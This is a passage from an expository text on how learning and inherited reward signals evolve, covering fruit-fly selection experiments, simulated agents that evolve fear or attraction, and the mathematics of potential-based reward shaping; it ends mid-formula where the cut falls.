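Fruit flies provide a direct test because an experimenter can control what each generation experiences. *Experimental evolution of learning ability in fruit flies* (Mery and Kawecki, 2002) reports a 51-generation experiment with eight populations exposed to a learning task and eight controls. *Experimental Evolutionary Biology of Learning in Drosophila melanogaster* (Mery, 2003) gives the full procedure. In each generation, 150 flies from each population could lay eggs on orange or pineapple jelly during three periods of three hours. In the first period only, one of the jellies given to the experimental flies contained quinine, which tastes bitter. The next generation came only from eggs laid in the third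 period on the jelly that had been free of quinine in the first.

The bitter jelly was pineapple in odd-numbered generations and orange in even-numbered ones. An inherited preference for either fruit would therefore have been wrong half the time, while experience was always reliable. In the model's terms, *f* was 0.5 and *r* was 1. The controls had the same alternation but never encountered quinine, so they had nothing to learn from.

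From about generation 15, the experimental flies clearly avoided the jelly that had earlier been bitter, while the controls showed no detectable response in the same test. When Mery trained the flies more intensively, the experimental flies changed their preference after a single 45-minute session with quinine, while the controls needed 135 to 225 minutes of training. With enough training, both groups reached the same level. The experimental flies also remembered longer. They still avoided the jelly three hours after training, but the controls' avoidance had disappeared within two hours.

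Several checks support the conclusion that learning itself had evolved. Without training, the two groups had the same preference for orange, so their inherited liking for the fruits had not changed. Both groups avoided quinine equally strongly after long training, so the experimental flies had not simply become more sensitive to it. The experimental flies also learned better than the controls when choosing between apple and tomato, which no generation had met during selection. Mery estimates that by generation 23 the ability to learn gave the experimental flies a 15% fitness advantage under these conditions.

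### Separating fixity from reliability

That experiment used only one combination of *f* and *r*. To test the model more fully, Dunlap and Stephens (2009), in *Components of change in the evolution of learning and unlearned preference*, independently varied how often the best action changed between generations and how reliable the flies' experience was. Dunlap-Lehtilä (2009), in *Change and reliability in the evolution of learning and memory*, reports that after 30 generations the interaction of the two determined where learning evolved. This supports the model over the simpler view that change between generations is enough to favour learning, because on that view the reliability of experience would have made no difference.

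The same reasoning applies to different kinds of cue. *Experimental evolution of prepared learning* (Dunlap and Stephens, 2014) describes an experiment in which fly populations lived for 40 generations in environments where smell, colour, both or neither reliably went with an unpleasant taste. Flies from populations in which smell had been reliable learned better about smells than about colours, and those from populations in which colour had been reliable learned better about colours.

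This result strengthens the explanation given earlier for Garcia's rats, which link illness to taste, and for quail, which link it more readily to colour. Rats and quail differ in many ways, and nobody recorded which cues their ancestors could rely on. In the flies, the experimenters set the reliability of each cue, and the flies' readiness to learn from each one evolved to match. *Origins of Knowledge* gives another example: birds that learn more easily to move on from a place where they have just found food than to return to it. This makes sense for a bird that feeds on nectar, since it has just emptied the flower.

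### Learning where the answer never changes

According to the first row of the table, selection should favour a fixed preference over learning when the same choice is always right. Mery and Kawecki (2004), in *The Effect of Learning on Experimental Evolution of Resource Preference in Drosophila*, tested this by breeding some populations only from eggs laid on orange and others only from eggs laid on pineapple, generation after generation. Half of each group first encountered quinine in the wrong fruit, so they could learn to avoid it, while the other half had to rely on inherited preference.

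The flies given an opportunity to learn became better learners, even though the right choice never changed. The table doesn't predict this because it assumes that a fixed preference for A is already at full strength. These flies initially laid 58% of their eggs on orange, so their inherited preference was far from perfect in either direction. An early model by Daniel Papaj had predicted that selection would favour learning until inherited preference caught up, and after nearly 50 generations it was still far from doing so.

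The experiment also tested the Baldwin effect, with opposite results for the two fruits. Among flies selected for pineapple, those with an opportunity to learn evolved a stronger inborn preference for it than those without. At generation 46, the four surviving populations of learners laid 45–52% of their eggs on pineapple without any training, compared with 41–43% in the four that had no opportunity to learn. Among flies selected for orange, learning slowed the change in inborn preference.

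Learning can slow the evolution of a preference because it hides inherited differences. If every fly learns to avoid pineapple, a fly born with a weak liking for orange does about as well as one born with a strong liking. The reason learning helped in the other direction is less clear. Mery and Kawecki suggest that flies born with a liking for pineapple may have laid their eggs on orange anyway, because flies tend to lay where others already have. Learning would have weakened that effect by moving more flies to pineapple. An insecticide accident at generation 27 destroyed 14 of the 39 populations, so the later comparisons rest on few populations. However, the opposite effects had already appeared at generation 23.

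### What learning costs

The drawbacks of being able to learn can be hard to see in an adult fly. To look for them, Mery put ten eggs from a population selected for learning in a vial with ten eggs from a standard laboratory strain, gave the larvae limited food, and counted how many of each survived. Populations selected for learning did worse than the controls. Crosses between populations with the same history gave a similar result, so inbreeding was not the cause. The larvae had not been trained, so the ability to learn put them at a disadvantage whether or not they used it.

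Mery and Kawecki later found that using the ability to learn also does harm, since flies that had formed a long-term memory died sooner without food or water. Lifespan and learning also trade off over generations. Joep Burger and colleagues reported in 2008 that flies selected for learning had lifespans about 15% shorter than controls, and that flies selected for long life learned about 40% less well when young. Butterflies show a trade-off too, as cabbage whites that learn better carry fewer eggs.

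The most familiar drawback of learning is the time an animal spends performing badly before it has learned. Bumblebees need practice before they can handle a new kind of flower efficiently, and some young birds die because they have not yet learned to find enough food. An inherited response avoids this period. So if an animal has to act well the first time, a slightly inaccurate instinct can be worth more than learning from perfectly reliable experience.

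### From learning by reward to learning without it

In all the fly experiments, the bitter taste of quinine was a primary punisher that signalled what to avoid. In *Breaching the Bottleneck*, Arnold, Suzuki and colleagues (2024) asked whether evolution can produce learning that no longer needs such a signal. Their simulated agents had to move towards a target on a flat surface. Each ten-step trial ended with a reward that was larger the closer the agent had come to the target. Each agent could see where the target was, but its view was rotated by a random angle that stayed fixed for its lifetime of 50 trials. No inherited rule could therefore turn what an agent saw into the right movement, so each agent had to learn its own rotation.

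Agents could learn in two ways. Ordinary reinforcement learning strengthened whatever had led to reward. A second mechanism changed the connections in the agent's network in response to the network's own activity. This mechanism had access to the target's position and the agent's last movement, but not to the reward.

In the run that Arnold and colleagues analysed most closely, reward-driven learning appeared by generation 3, and the other mechanism began to assist it at about generation 5. From generation 10, the other mechanism was increasingly sufficient on its own. After generation 100, reward-driven learning contributed almost nothing, and by the end of the 1,500 generations it had been switched off. The final agents began each lifetime by moving in much the same direction, then curved towards the target. The opening movement seems to have been a test, because the shift in the target's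 apparent position after a known movement reveals the rotation.

These agents performed well within 5 to 10 trials, while an agent that had not evolved and learned only from reward took over 3,000. Abandoning reward explains only part of this 300-fold difference, because agents that evolved with reward-driven learning alone also became much faster, reaching a score of about 0.7 out of 1 in 50 trials. Reward-driven learning was also essential at the start. When Arnold and colleagues removed it from the whole experiment, the agents had learned nothing useful after 1,500 generations.

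Reward still determined which agents became parents, but individuals no longer needed to receive it. The final agents had inherited the assumption that reaching the target was good, along with a fast way to reach it. If the experimenters had begun to reward agents for staying away, these agents would have kept approaching, because nothing in their learning could register the change. A slower learner that depended on reward would have adjusted. Giving up the reward signal thus makes learning faster in a familiar kind of task but creates a new mismatch if the goal changes.

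The simulation also differs from natural evolution in that half of the mutations to ordinary connection weights moved them towards values the parent had learned, which biological inheritance does not normally do. Midler and Pan Vazquez (2025), in *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, avoided this by letting offspring inherit only the weights their parents had before learning. They selected networks for their performance after some training. Networks learning which attributes belong to which plants and animals needed 1,597 rounds of training without evolution, but 148 after 4,000 generations of it.

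Before training, however, the evolved networks were no better at the task than at the start. Selection had produced a readiness to learn, but not the inborn ability that Baldwin's argument might lead one to expect. This is probably because fitness depended only on performance after training, so being good at the task beforehand brought no advantage. In Hinton and Nowlan's model, by contrast, every failed try reduced a creature's chance of reproducing. A learned behaviour becomes inborn only if the period of learning reduces fitness.

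### Fixing some parts and learning others

These results suggest that the same animal can rely on fixed signals for some things and learning for others. The condition under which selection favours learning applies separately to each thing an animal has to get right, and *f* and *r* can differ widely among them. A rat can inherit the link between taste and illness because it holds nearly everywhere, but it has to learn which food is poisonous because that varies from place to place. The monkeys that learn to fear snakes by watching others show a similar division, as do the simulated agents that inherit a reward for water but learn which corner it is in.

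In *Evolving Inborn Knowledge For Fast Adaptation in Dynamic POMDP Problems*, Ben-Iwhiwhu, Chen and colleagues (2020) found that evolution can produce this division without a designer specifying it. Their agents travelled through a branching maze with the goal at one endpoint, and the goal moved to a different endpoint at an unpredictable time. The agents saw only images and never received the reward as a signal, although their total reward determined whether they reproduced. The same sight marked the goal in every generation, and the evolved networks could recognise it. They used it to learn where the goal was and to search again after the goal moved.

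Here the agent treats a sight as good because it went with success in earlier generations, so the inherited part is a hard-wired proxy in the full sense. The learned part can correct a wrong belief about where the goal is, but not a wrong value for the sight. If the sight stopped marking the goal, the agent would still learn where the sight appears just as efficiently, and would go to the wrong place.

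## From 1991: simulated agents that evolve fear and pleasure

The maze agents inherited a value for a sight, but no reward signal trained them during their lives. In another line of simulations, each agent receives a reward signal, and evolution determines what triggers it. With simulated agents, unlike rats or monkeys, an experimenter can start with a population that has no particular fears or pleasures, follow it for hundreds of generations, and then read the strength of each fear or pleasure directly from the agents' genes.

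These simulations nest the two searches that Singh and colleagues distinguished. In the inner loop, which lasts one lifetime, an agent learns behaviour from the reward function it inherited. In the outer loop, agents that survive and reproduce pass on their reward functions with small random changes, and their offspring start learning from scratch. Learning changes what an agent does but not what it finds rewarding. An agent that inherits a liking for something harmful will learn to get it efficiently, so it will probably leave few offspring.

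### Plants, carnivores and trees

Ackley and Littman (1992), in *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*, asked whether agents could learn if natural selection were the only feedback. Their agents moved around a grid with plants to eat, carnivores that attacked them, walls that injured them and trees to hide in. Each agent had two small neural networks, programs that add up their inputs with different weights. The action network chose the next move from what the agent sensed. The evaluation network used the same inputs to produce a single number for how good the situation was. Agents inherited the starting weights of both networks. Learning changed only the action network, so the evaluation network's response to each cue was a hard-wired proxy.

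The reward for a move was the change in the evaluation that followed it. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026) rebuilt the simulation and published its details in *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*. In their version, the agent's signal for a plant is 0.5 when the plant is four squares away and rises to 0.67, 0.83 and 1 as the agent gets closer. If the evaluation network has a positive weight for plants, each step closer brings a reward before the agent has eaten anything. If it has a negative weight for carnivores, a step that brings a carnivore closer lowers the evaluation, and the agent becomes less likely to repeat that step.

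Ackley and Littman compared five kinds of population: agents that both learned and evolved, agents that only learned, agents that only evolved, agents with fixed random networks, and agents that moved at random. Each run ended when the population died out or after a million steps. Populations with both learning and evolution did best. Learning alone did better than evolution alone, and Ackley and Littman suggested this was because a good evaluation is easier to produce than a good set of actions.

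A rough count supports this explanation. Suppose an agent can see plants in four directions and codes its move with two on-off outputs. To reward approaching a plant in any direction, the evaluation network needs positive weights on four inputs, which happens by chance one time in 16. To make the agent approach without learning, the action network needs the right sign on eight connections, which happens by chance one time in 256.

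Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo point out that the original study gave no variance estimates or statistical tests. They ran 4,000 trials of each kind of population and recorded how long the agents took to die out.

| Population | Mean survival in steps (limit 2,000) | Trials with survivors at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Learning and evolution | 1,075 | 12.0% |
| Learning only | 1,015 | 8.7% |
| Fixed random networks | 905 | 3.3% |
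| Random movement | 864 | 3.3% |
| Evolution only | 837 | 2.3% |

The order at the top of the table matches the original result. Evolution alone came last, behind even random movement, but a limit of 2,000 steps gives selection very little time, so the table is a poor guide to what evolution can do over many generations. The ranking also depends on the agents' design. When Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo replaced the networks with short lists of if-then rules, populations that only learned lasted 1,149 steps on average, longer than the network populations that both learned and evolved.

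### An evaluation that decays

Ackley and Littman let one successful population run far beyond the original time limit and tracked how fast different genes changed. A gene that affects survival changes slowly, because selection removes most of its mutations. Early in the run, the genes for evaluating plants were stable. Later the genes for moving towards plants became stable, and the genes for evaluating plants began to drift.

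The likely reason is that newborn agents had evolved to approach plants without learning to. Agents that evaluated plants poorly then ate about as well as those that evaluated them correctly, so selection no longer removed harmful mutations in the evaluation. This is a later stage of the Baldwin effect, in which an inherited signal first lets agents learn a behaviour, and selection stops maintaining the signal once the behaviour is inborn.

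An experiment by Batali and Grundy fits this explanation. They gave some agents random action weights at birth, so these agents could not inherit good behaviour. In one of the two designs they tested this way, the agents' evaluations matched fitness more closely than in populations that could inherit good behaviour. In the other design, the match was about the same.

A decayed evaluation may do little harm as long as the inborn behaviour works. But if the surroundings change and the agent has to learn again, it will learn to seek whatever the decayed evaluation happens to favour.

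### Why one evaluation must be unlearned

Ackley and Littman gave the evaluation network a fairly easy task. As Batali and Grundy note, its inputs were the agent's health and energy, and these determined which agents died and which reproduced. Batali and Grundy wanted to know whether a useful evaluation could also evolve from inputs that were harder to interpret. They began by arguing that learning can't supply every evaluation.

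Something must evaluate the results of learning and direct the change in behaviour. If the animal learned this evaluation, another evaluation must have directed that learning, and so on. Because an animal has a limited number of mechanisms, the series must end with an evaluation that it did not learn.

One possible way out of the series is to have two learned evaluations correct each other. They might come to agree, but nothing would ensure that what they agreed on improved fitness. Samuel's checkers program had a similar weakness.

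The argument is sound for any learning that an evaluation directs, but it doesn't show how many evaluations an animal must inherit, which cues they should respond to, or how accurate they have to be. It also doesn't require a separate reward signal, and the final agents that Arnold and colleagues evolved learned without one.

### Evaluations that are wrong in useful ways

Batali and Grundy used worlds small enough to list in full so that they could see how accurate an evolved evaluation becomes. Each world had 16 states, with four possible actions in each. The agent's only input was the number of its current state, written as four binary digits. It never received the fitness value of any state, so it could learn something useful only if evolution had given it an evaluation that correlated with fitness.

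They tried three ways of choosing an action. An agent could go straight from the state to an action, predict how good each action would be and pick the best, or predict the next state and evaluate that. Each design had a fixed-network version and a learning version, making six in all. They evolved populations of 60 agents and repeated each combination of world and design ten times. The table gives the average fitness per action after 200 generations for the first design. The learning agents went through all 16 states 500 times, and their scores include their early mistakes.

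| World | What an action does | Fitness of the states | Fixed | Learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count-flip | Flips one of the four digits | +1 with two 1s, −1 with three or four, otherwise 0 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| Mod-inc | Moves 0 to 3 states forward | −1, 0, +1, repeating | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Small-world | Moves 1 to 3 states forward, in a pattern that repeats every three states | +1, −1, 0, 0, repeating | 0.44 | 0.63 |

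Learning reliably helped only in small-world. The differences in the other two rows are small enough to be due to chance. Batali and Grundy explain this by how evolution and learning can split the problem. An agent has to know which states are good and which action leads where. In small-world each of these is a fairly simple pattern, but the combined rule for choosing the best action in each state is more complicated. Evolution could find the first pattern and learning could find the second. In count-flip the combined rule was simple enough to evolve directly, and in mod-inc the separate patterns were about as hard as those in count-flip, so splitting the problem brought little benefit.

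Even in small-world, the correlation between the evolved evaluations and the true fitness of the states levelled off at only a little over 0.7, where 1 would be a perfect match. Batali and Grundy examined one agent closely and found that some of its errors were helpful. The agent gave values close to 1 to the states worth +1 and close to 0 to those worth −1, but it also gave high values to three states whose true worth was 0.

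Such an error can help, as it did in state 12. Two of the four actions there lead to a state worth −1, and the other two lead to states 14 and 15, both worth 0. The agent's learning rule strengthened an action if the agent evaluated the resulting state above 0.5 and weakened it otherwise. The agent evaluated state 14 at about 0.75, so it learned to go there, which kept it away from the two harmful actions. If it had accurately evaluated neutral states at exactly 0.5, the rule would have weakened all four actions, and the agent would have had no reason to settle on a harmless one. The inflated value made up for a rule that classed results only as good or bad and could not favor an action for being the best available.

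One agent of the third design almost always predicted the next state incorrectly, because it had inherited a strong tendency to set the first binary digit to 1. This merged the 16 states into eight pairs. In small-world the two states in each pair have the same fitness, so the agent lost no information about fitness and had fewer cases to learn. In populations of this design, the predictions became slightly less accurate over the generations while the agents' behaviour improved.

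These findings show that an evaluation can be useful without being accurate, since selection acts on the whole system's behaviour, but they do not show that distortion is better than accuracy in general. A direct test would replace an evolved evaluation with an accurate one and compare the agents' fitness, whereas Batali and Grundy inspected the networks of individual agents. Batali and Grundy call any generalisation from three very simple worlds provisional.

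### Rewards for food and effort

Batali and Grundy chose parents by a score. Kanagawa and Doya (2024), in *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action*, replaced the score with births and deaths. Their agents gained energy by eating and lost it by moving and staying alive. Agents with high energy were more likely to reproduce, and agents that were old or low on energy were more likely to die. Each agent inherited one reward weight for food and another for movement.

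A positive weight for food evolved from random starting values. Kanagawa and Doya expected the weight for movement to become negative, like fatigue, because movement uses energy, but it became strongly positive in some cases and slightly negative in others. Normal food gave 1 unit of energy, and they also tried a poor food that gave 0.2 and a poisonous one that took away 0.4. The weights for these two foods were less stable than the weight for normal food, probably because selection acts weakly on a cue that has little effect on energy.

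### The evolution of fear

Kanagawa and Doya (2025) added predators in *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship*, revised in February 2026. Both species are discs in a walled square. Prey gain one unit of energy from each food item they touch with the front of their bodies. Predators eat only prey and get 60% of their victim's energy. A prey needs about 20 to 30 units to reproduce and a predator about 240 to 260, so a predator has to make many kills.

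At each step, an agent's reward is:

r = w_eat · n + 0.01 · w_act · f + 0.1 · w_prey · s_prey + 0.1 · w_pred · s_pred

Here n is the number of items or prey the agent has just eaten, and f is the force of its movement as a fraction of the maximum. The signal s_prey measures how near the closest visible prey is, from 0 when none is in range to 1 on contact, and s_pred does the same for predators. The four weights marked w are inherited, can be positive or negative, and start near 0. The constants 0.01 and 0.1 shrink the rewards that an agent can get at every step, because meals are much rarer.

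A prey with a w_pred of −20 that sees a predator at a nearness of 0.5 receives a reward of 0.1 × −20 × 0.5 = −1 on that step. If its food weight is 10, ten such steps cancel the reward from one meal. With a w_pred of +20, it would instead receive +1 per step.

The prey inherit these weights, but every newborn starts with a random network and has to learn by reinforcement how to move, find food and escape. An inherited dislike of seeing predators is useful because a prey cannot learn from being eaten. If it turns away in time, the unpleasant signal weakens, which makes it more likely to turn away again. A prey with a w_pred of 0 gets no such reinforcement when it escapes.

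Kanagawa and Doya ran the standard version five times from different random starting points. Each run lasted 10.24 million steps, or about 470 to 500 generations of prey and 47 to 59 of predators. In three runs, most prey ended with a negative weight for seeing predators, which is fear in the functional sense used here. In the other two, most prey ended with a positive weight.

Predators could catch prey only with a mouth at the front, and Kanagawa and Doya also varied the mouth's width, from a 40-degree arc to an 80-degree one. When predators had wider mouths, the prey evolved a more negative weight for predators, a more positive weight for other prey, and a smaller weight for food. The average number of prey fell from 398 with the smallest mouth to 349 with the medium one and 331 with the largest. More dangerous predators thus produced stronger fear, as expected if selection adjusts the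 strength of the signal to the harm.

More surprisingly, the predators' own reward for eating became negative in most runs with the widest mouth. Kanagawa and Doya suggest that restraint kept the predators from wiping out their food supply. In one run where the predators died out, they had strong rewards for eating and for seeing prey just before the prey population collapsed. But this benefit to the whole population does not by itself explain why a restrained predator would leave more offspring than a greedy neighbour. Restraint could evolve more easily if the prey that a predator spared went mostly to its relatives.

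### Prey that are drawn to predators

In the two runs where most prey had a positive weight for predators, they also had a strongly positive weight for other prey. Kanagawa and Doya therefore proposed that living in groups had replaced individual escape as the main defence. To investigate, they traced the prey's family tree in one of the other runs, where it had split into two lineages after about 5 million steps.

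In the first lineage, most prey had positive weights for predators and lived in larger groups. In the second, prey were more often alone and turned away more sharply when they faced a predator. The two lineages coexisted for millions of steps, until the second overtook the first between 8 and 9 million steps. Similar splits appeared in the other runs. Prey can survive either by grouping or by escaping alone, and how much a prey benefits from fearing predators depends on which strategy its other weights support.

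Grouping can explain why fear would be weak, but not why the weight would become clearly positive. One possible reason is that a predator can't bite what is behind it, so following one may be fairly safe. Another is that the predators in these runs had become less dangerous to approach. The predators' weight for seeing prey stayed near zero only in the two runs where most prey were drawn to predators. Kanagawa and Doya suggest that these predators did not need to seek prey that came to them. Alternatively, weak pursuit may have come first and made it less harmful for prey to approach. The simulations do not show which of these explanations is correct.

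When food grew back faster, there were more predators and slightly fewer prey, yet most prey had a positive weight for predators, so fear did not simply increase with the number of predators. This fits the grouping explanation, because prey were also less solitary when food was plentiful and may have relied more on the group.

### Pits with food around them

In a final experiment, Kanagawa and Doya replaced the predators with stationary pits. An agent that ran into a pit lost 10 units of energy, as much as it gained from ten items of food. The agents inherited a weight for seeing pits instead of one for seeing predators. This weight became positive in all five reported runs.

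Food seems to be the explanation. New food appeared at random places, but much of it accumulated around the pits, presumably because agents ate the food in safer places first. Agents drawn to pits therefore found more to eat. Many agents died close to pits, but some survived three or four collisions.

Invented figures show how this can favour an attraction to danger. Suppose that in a given period an agent finds 6 items in the open, or 20 near the pits, where it also has one collision. It does better near the pits, gaining 20 − 10 = 10 units compared with 6 in the open. If food were equally common everywhere, it would gain 6 − 10 = −4 units near the pits, and selection would favour an aversion.

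An inherited signal therefore tracks the net effect on fitness of responding to a cue, and danger is only part of that effect. The bitter fruit showed this too, but the pits also show that a harmful thing can be a good sign of something else. If food stopped collecting around the pits, the inherited attraction would no longer suit the environment, and agents would keep approaching the pits without any benefit.

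The reward formula makes the result more extreme than it would be in an animal that feels pain. The formula has no term for losing energy, so running into a pit did not punish the agent directly. An animal that felt pain on contact could like the area around a pit and still learn not to fall in. These agents had only one signal for both the area and the pit, and the food outweighed the injuries.

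Kanagawa and Doya conclude that hunting by active predators was important for the evolution of fear. The comparison with pits is weak evidence for this, because the pits differed from the predators in several ways. The pits did not move or multiply, agents often survived a single collision, and food gathered around them. Simulations with lethal pits, moving pits or evenly spread food would show which difference mattered.

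### How much five runs can show

Each run contains many thousands of agents, but they share ancestors and surroundings, so only the five runs count as independent tests. If the weight for predators were equally likely to end up negative or positive, there would be a 50% chance of three or more of the five runs coming out negative. The standard experiment shows that fear can evolve under these conditions, but not that it usually does. The pits give firmer evidence about direction, since five positive results out of five would happen by chance only one time in 32.

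The study also leaves out runs in which a population died out. It uses five of six runs with the widest mouth, five of six with the least food, five of seven with pits, and only five of thirteen with the most food. Extinction is probably related to the weights that evolve. In the excluded run with the widest mouth, the prey's average weight for predators fell suddenly as the number of prey collapsed, probably because the predators ate those that feared them least. The surviving runs may therefore misrepresent which weights evolve most often, especially where food was plentiful.

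The experimenters also gave the prey sensors that already distinguished predators from other prey and from food, so evolution only had to set the sign and strength of a response. A real species must also evolve a way to recognise its predators, and the cue it evolves may be crude, such as a dark shape that grows quickly overhead. Batali and Grundy's agents faced a harder problem, because nothing in their inputs marked a state as good or bad.

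Another limit is that the sensors cover only the 120 degrees in front of the prey, so an agent with a negative weight can end the unpleasant signal by turning round, even if the predator is still close behind. Prey also evolved a positive weight for movement, which probably carried them away once they had turned. Because the four weights are fixed for life, prey can't inherit a rule that makes them less afraid when they badly need food.

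### Fear as a state in simulated fish

Jarl Giske and colleagues modeled fear differently in a fish simulation published in 2013. Their fish move up and down in the sea, where light, food, competitors and predators vary with depth and time. Genes determine how strongly each thing a fish perceives contributes to fear or hunger. The stronger of the two controls the whole animal and narrows its attention, so a frightened fish and a hungry one in the same place can respond to different things and move differently.

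This is close to Cosmides and Tooby's view of an emotion as a program that coordinates other programs. The fish don't learn from rewards during their lives. Selection shapes what frightens them and what they do when frightened. They can therefore act well from birth, but an individual fish can't discover a new way to escape. Kanagawa and Doya's prey can learn any movement that makes the predator's image recede, but they risk being caught while still learning.

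Unlike the prey, Giske's fish can also let hunger override fear. In the model, this narrowing of attention sometimes mattered more for growth and survival than where the fish swam. In 2014, Giske and colleagues found that populations in the same environment evolved similar behaviour from different sets of genes, because many combinations of sensitivity and response lead to the same action. A fish that is easily frightened but reacts mildly may behave much like one that is seldom frightened but reacts strongly. The strength of a single inherited response is therefore hard to interpret on its own, just as the prey's weight for predators is in the other model.

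## From 1999: the mathematics of a reward that replaces foresight

The simulated prey that disliked the sight of predators could turn away in time without predicting that a predator would kill them. A result in reinforcement learning lets researchers calculate exactly how strong such a signal must be for an agent with no foresight to choose as well as one that looks far ahead. The result came from work on programs that learn slowly because their reward comes only at the end of a long task. Programmers often add smaller rewards along the way, which they call reward shaping, a term borrowed from B. F. Skinner's method of training animals through a series of easier tasks.

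### A bicycle that went in circles

Extra rewards can teach a program the wrong thing. In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. It rode in circles of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, collecting the reward on the part of each lap that led towards the goal.

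Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, reduces the problem to a row of places leading to a goal. Each step gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal gives 100. If a programmer adds 3 for every step toward the goal, a step forward gives −1 + 3 = 2 and a step back gives −1, so an agent gains 1 each time it steps forward and back. If delayed rewards count as much as immediate ones, repeating this forever earns more than going to the goal. If the programmer also subtracts 3 for every step back, the agent loses 2 each time it steps forward and back, so it heads for the goal instead.

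The repair works because the extra reward now depends only on position. Each place has a number, called its potential, which is like height on a hill. The extra reward for each move is the change in potential, positive uphill and negative downhill, so the extra rewards on any round trip add up to zero.

### The shaping theorem

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this idea into a general rule. If Φ(s) is the potential of state s and γ is the discount factor, the extra reward for moving from s to s′ is:

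F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

They proved that adding F to the original reward does not change the best policy, where a policy is a rule that picks an action in each state. This holds for any potential, even a badly chosen one.

To see why, suppose an agent passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. Its extra rewards have a discounted total of:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

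The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) from the second, and the later terms cancel in the same way, leaving only −Φ(s₀). The potential of the starting state doesn't depend on what the agent does next, so every course of action changes in value by the same amount, and the best one remains the best.

Ng and colleagues also proved that any added reward without the potential form will make an agent prefer a worse policy in some worlds, although multiplying all rewards by a positive number is harmless. A programmer who uses another form needs to know something about the particular world to rule this out.

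The cancellation requires that the agent's life never ends or ends in a state with a potential of zero. Otherwise some potential is left over at the end, and the amount can depend on what the agent does. For a similar reason, adding the same constant to every reward is harmless only if the agent can't affect how long it lives. Suppose an agent can finish in one step for a reward of 1 or in ten steps for a reward of 2. Without discounting, it prefers the ten steps. Subtracting 0.2 at every step changes the totals to 0.8 and 0, so the agent prefers to finish in one step.

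Ackley and Littman's simulated agents learned from a reward close to this form, the change in an inherited evaluation, but they received no other reward. If they had learned from the undiscounted sum of all their future rewards, the gains and losses along the way would have cancelled, leaving only the difference between their first and last evaluations. The evaluation could guide them to food because they learned from its immediate changes.

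### A potential equal to the true value

Shaping can speed up learning even though it leaves the best policy unchanged. Ng and colleagues tested it on a square grid, where an agent started in one corner and had to reach the opposite corner. Each move succeeded with probability 0.8 and otherwise went in a random direction. They set the potential to minus the estimated number of steps to the goal, which was the distance along the grid divided by 0.8. The agent learned faster with this potential than without shaping, and it also did so with a potential half as large.

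That estimate approximates the optimal value function, V\*, which is the value function of an agent that always acts as well as possible. If the potential is exactly V\*, the reward for taking action a in state s becomes, on average:

r + γV\*(s′) − V\*(s) = Q\*(s, a) − V\*(s)

Here Q\*(s, a) is the true value that Q-learning estimates for action a in state s. The best action has Q\* equal to V\*, so its new reward averages 0, and every worse action has a negative average. A myopic agent, with its discount factor set to 0, can therefore act optimally by comparing immediate rewards. As Klassen notes, the value of every state in the altered problem is 0, which makes learning easy.

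The theorem alone does not guarantee this, because it compares the two reward functions for an agent that keeps the same discount factor. Any potential preserves the choices of an agent that looks far enough ahead, but a myopic agent needs a potential that ranks the immediate options correctly. Someone, or some process such as natural selection, must already have built the future effects into that potential.

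The new reward also has the same form as the prediction error in the temporal-difference rule. Here the agent has the values from the start, so it can use the error itself as a reward.

### The bitter fruit with a discount factor

The earlier fruit example counted a loss in three days the same as a loss today. Suppose instead the discount factor is 0.9 per day. Eating still brings 2 units at once and an expected harm of 5 units three days later. That harm is worth −5 × 0.9³ = −3.645 today, so eating is worth 2 − 3.645 = −1.645, and the agent should refuse.

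The potential is calculated by working backwards from the harm. The state in which the harm is about to arrive has a value of −5, the state a day earlier −4.5, and the state a day before that −4.05. The state in which the agent has just found the fruit has a value of 0, because the agent's best choice at that point is to walk away. The shaped reward for eating is therefore 2 + 0.9 × (−4.05) − 0 = −1.645. An inherited aversion of 3.645 at the first bite has the same effect.

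If the expected harm falls to 0.5, eating is worth 2 − 0.5 × 0.729 = +1.64, but an agent that inherited the old potential still receives −1.645 when it eats. The table shows the rewards over the three days, using the average harm.

| When | Harm of 5, plain reward | Harm of 5, with potential | Harm of 0.5, plain reward | Harm of 0.5, with old potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On eating | 2 | −1.645 | 2 | −1.645 |
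| One day later | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two days later | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Three days later | −5 | 0 | −0.5 | +4.5 |
| Discounted total | −1.645 | −1.645 | +1.64 | +1.64 |

While the harm is 5, the potential moves all of its discounted effect to the moment of eating, so the illness itself brings no further punishment on average. After the harm falls, the agent receives a reward of 4.5 on the third day, because it was already punished for a much worse illness than the one it gets. This delayed reward corrects the outdated signal, since −1.645 + 0.729 × 4.5 = +1.64.

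A myopic agent never counts the 4.5, so it refuses the fruit in every generation until selection changes the signal. A farsighted learner can discover that eating the fruit now is worthwhile, but only by eating it. If its estimates all start at 0 and its learning rate is 0.5, the first bite lowers its estimate for eating to −0.82, and a learner that never experimented would stop there. With further bites, the estimate keeps falling until the third, when it reaches −1.44, and becomes positive only after the seventh.

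In 2003, Eric Wiewiora showed that, for agents that learn values step by step, adding a potential is equivalent to starting with different value estimates. The potential acts as an inherited first guess that experience gradually replaces, so an outdated potential delays such a learner but does not mislead it permanently. The myopic agent depends entirely on the guess because it has no later estimate to replace it.

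Between these two extremes, an agent may look ahead but discount more steeply than the world requires. It will come to prefer the safer fruit if −1.645 + 4.5g³ is above 0, where g is its own daily discount factor, that is, if g exceeds about 0.715. In 2021 Ching-An Cheng, Andrey Kolobov and Adith Swaminathan developed a method that deliberately shortens how far ahead a program looks and gives it a rough estimate of future value. A good estimate lets the program learn faster, while a poor one biases its choices, and the bias grows as the horizon shortens.

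### Choosing a reward by the fitness it produces

The shaping theorem starts from a reward that the programmer wants the agent to maximise. Natural selection has no such restriction, because it can favour any reward function that leads to more descendants, whatever behaviour that function would treat as best in the long run. Singh and colleagues built this into their definition of an optimal reward function:

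r\* = the r that maximises the average of F(h)

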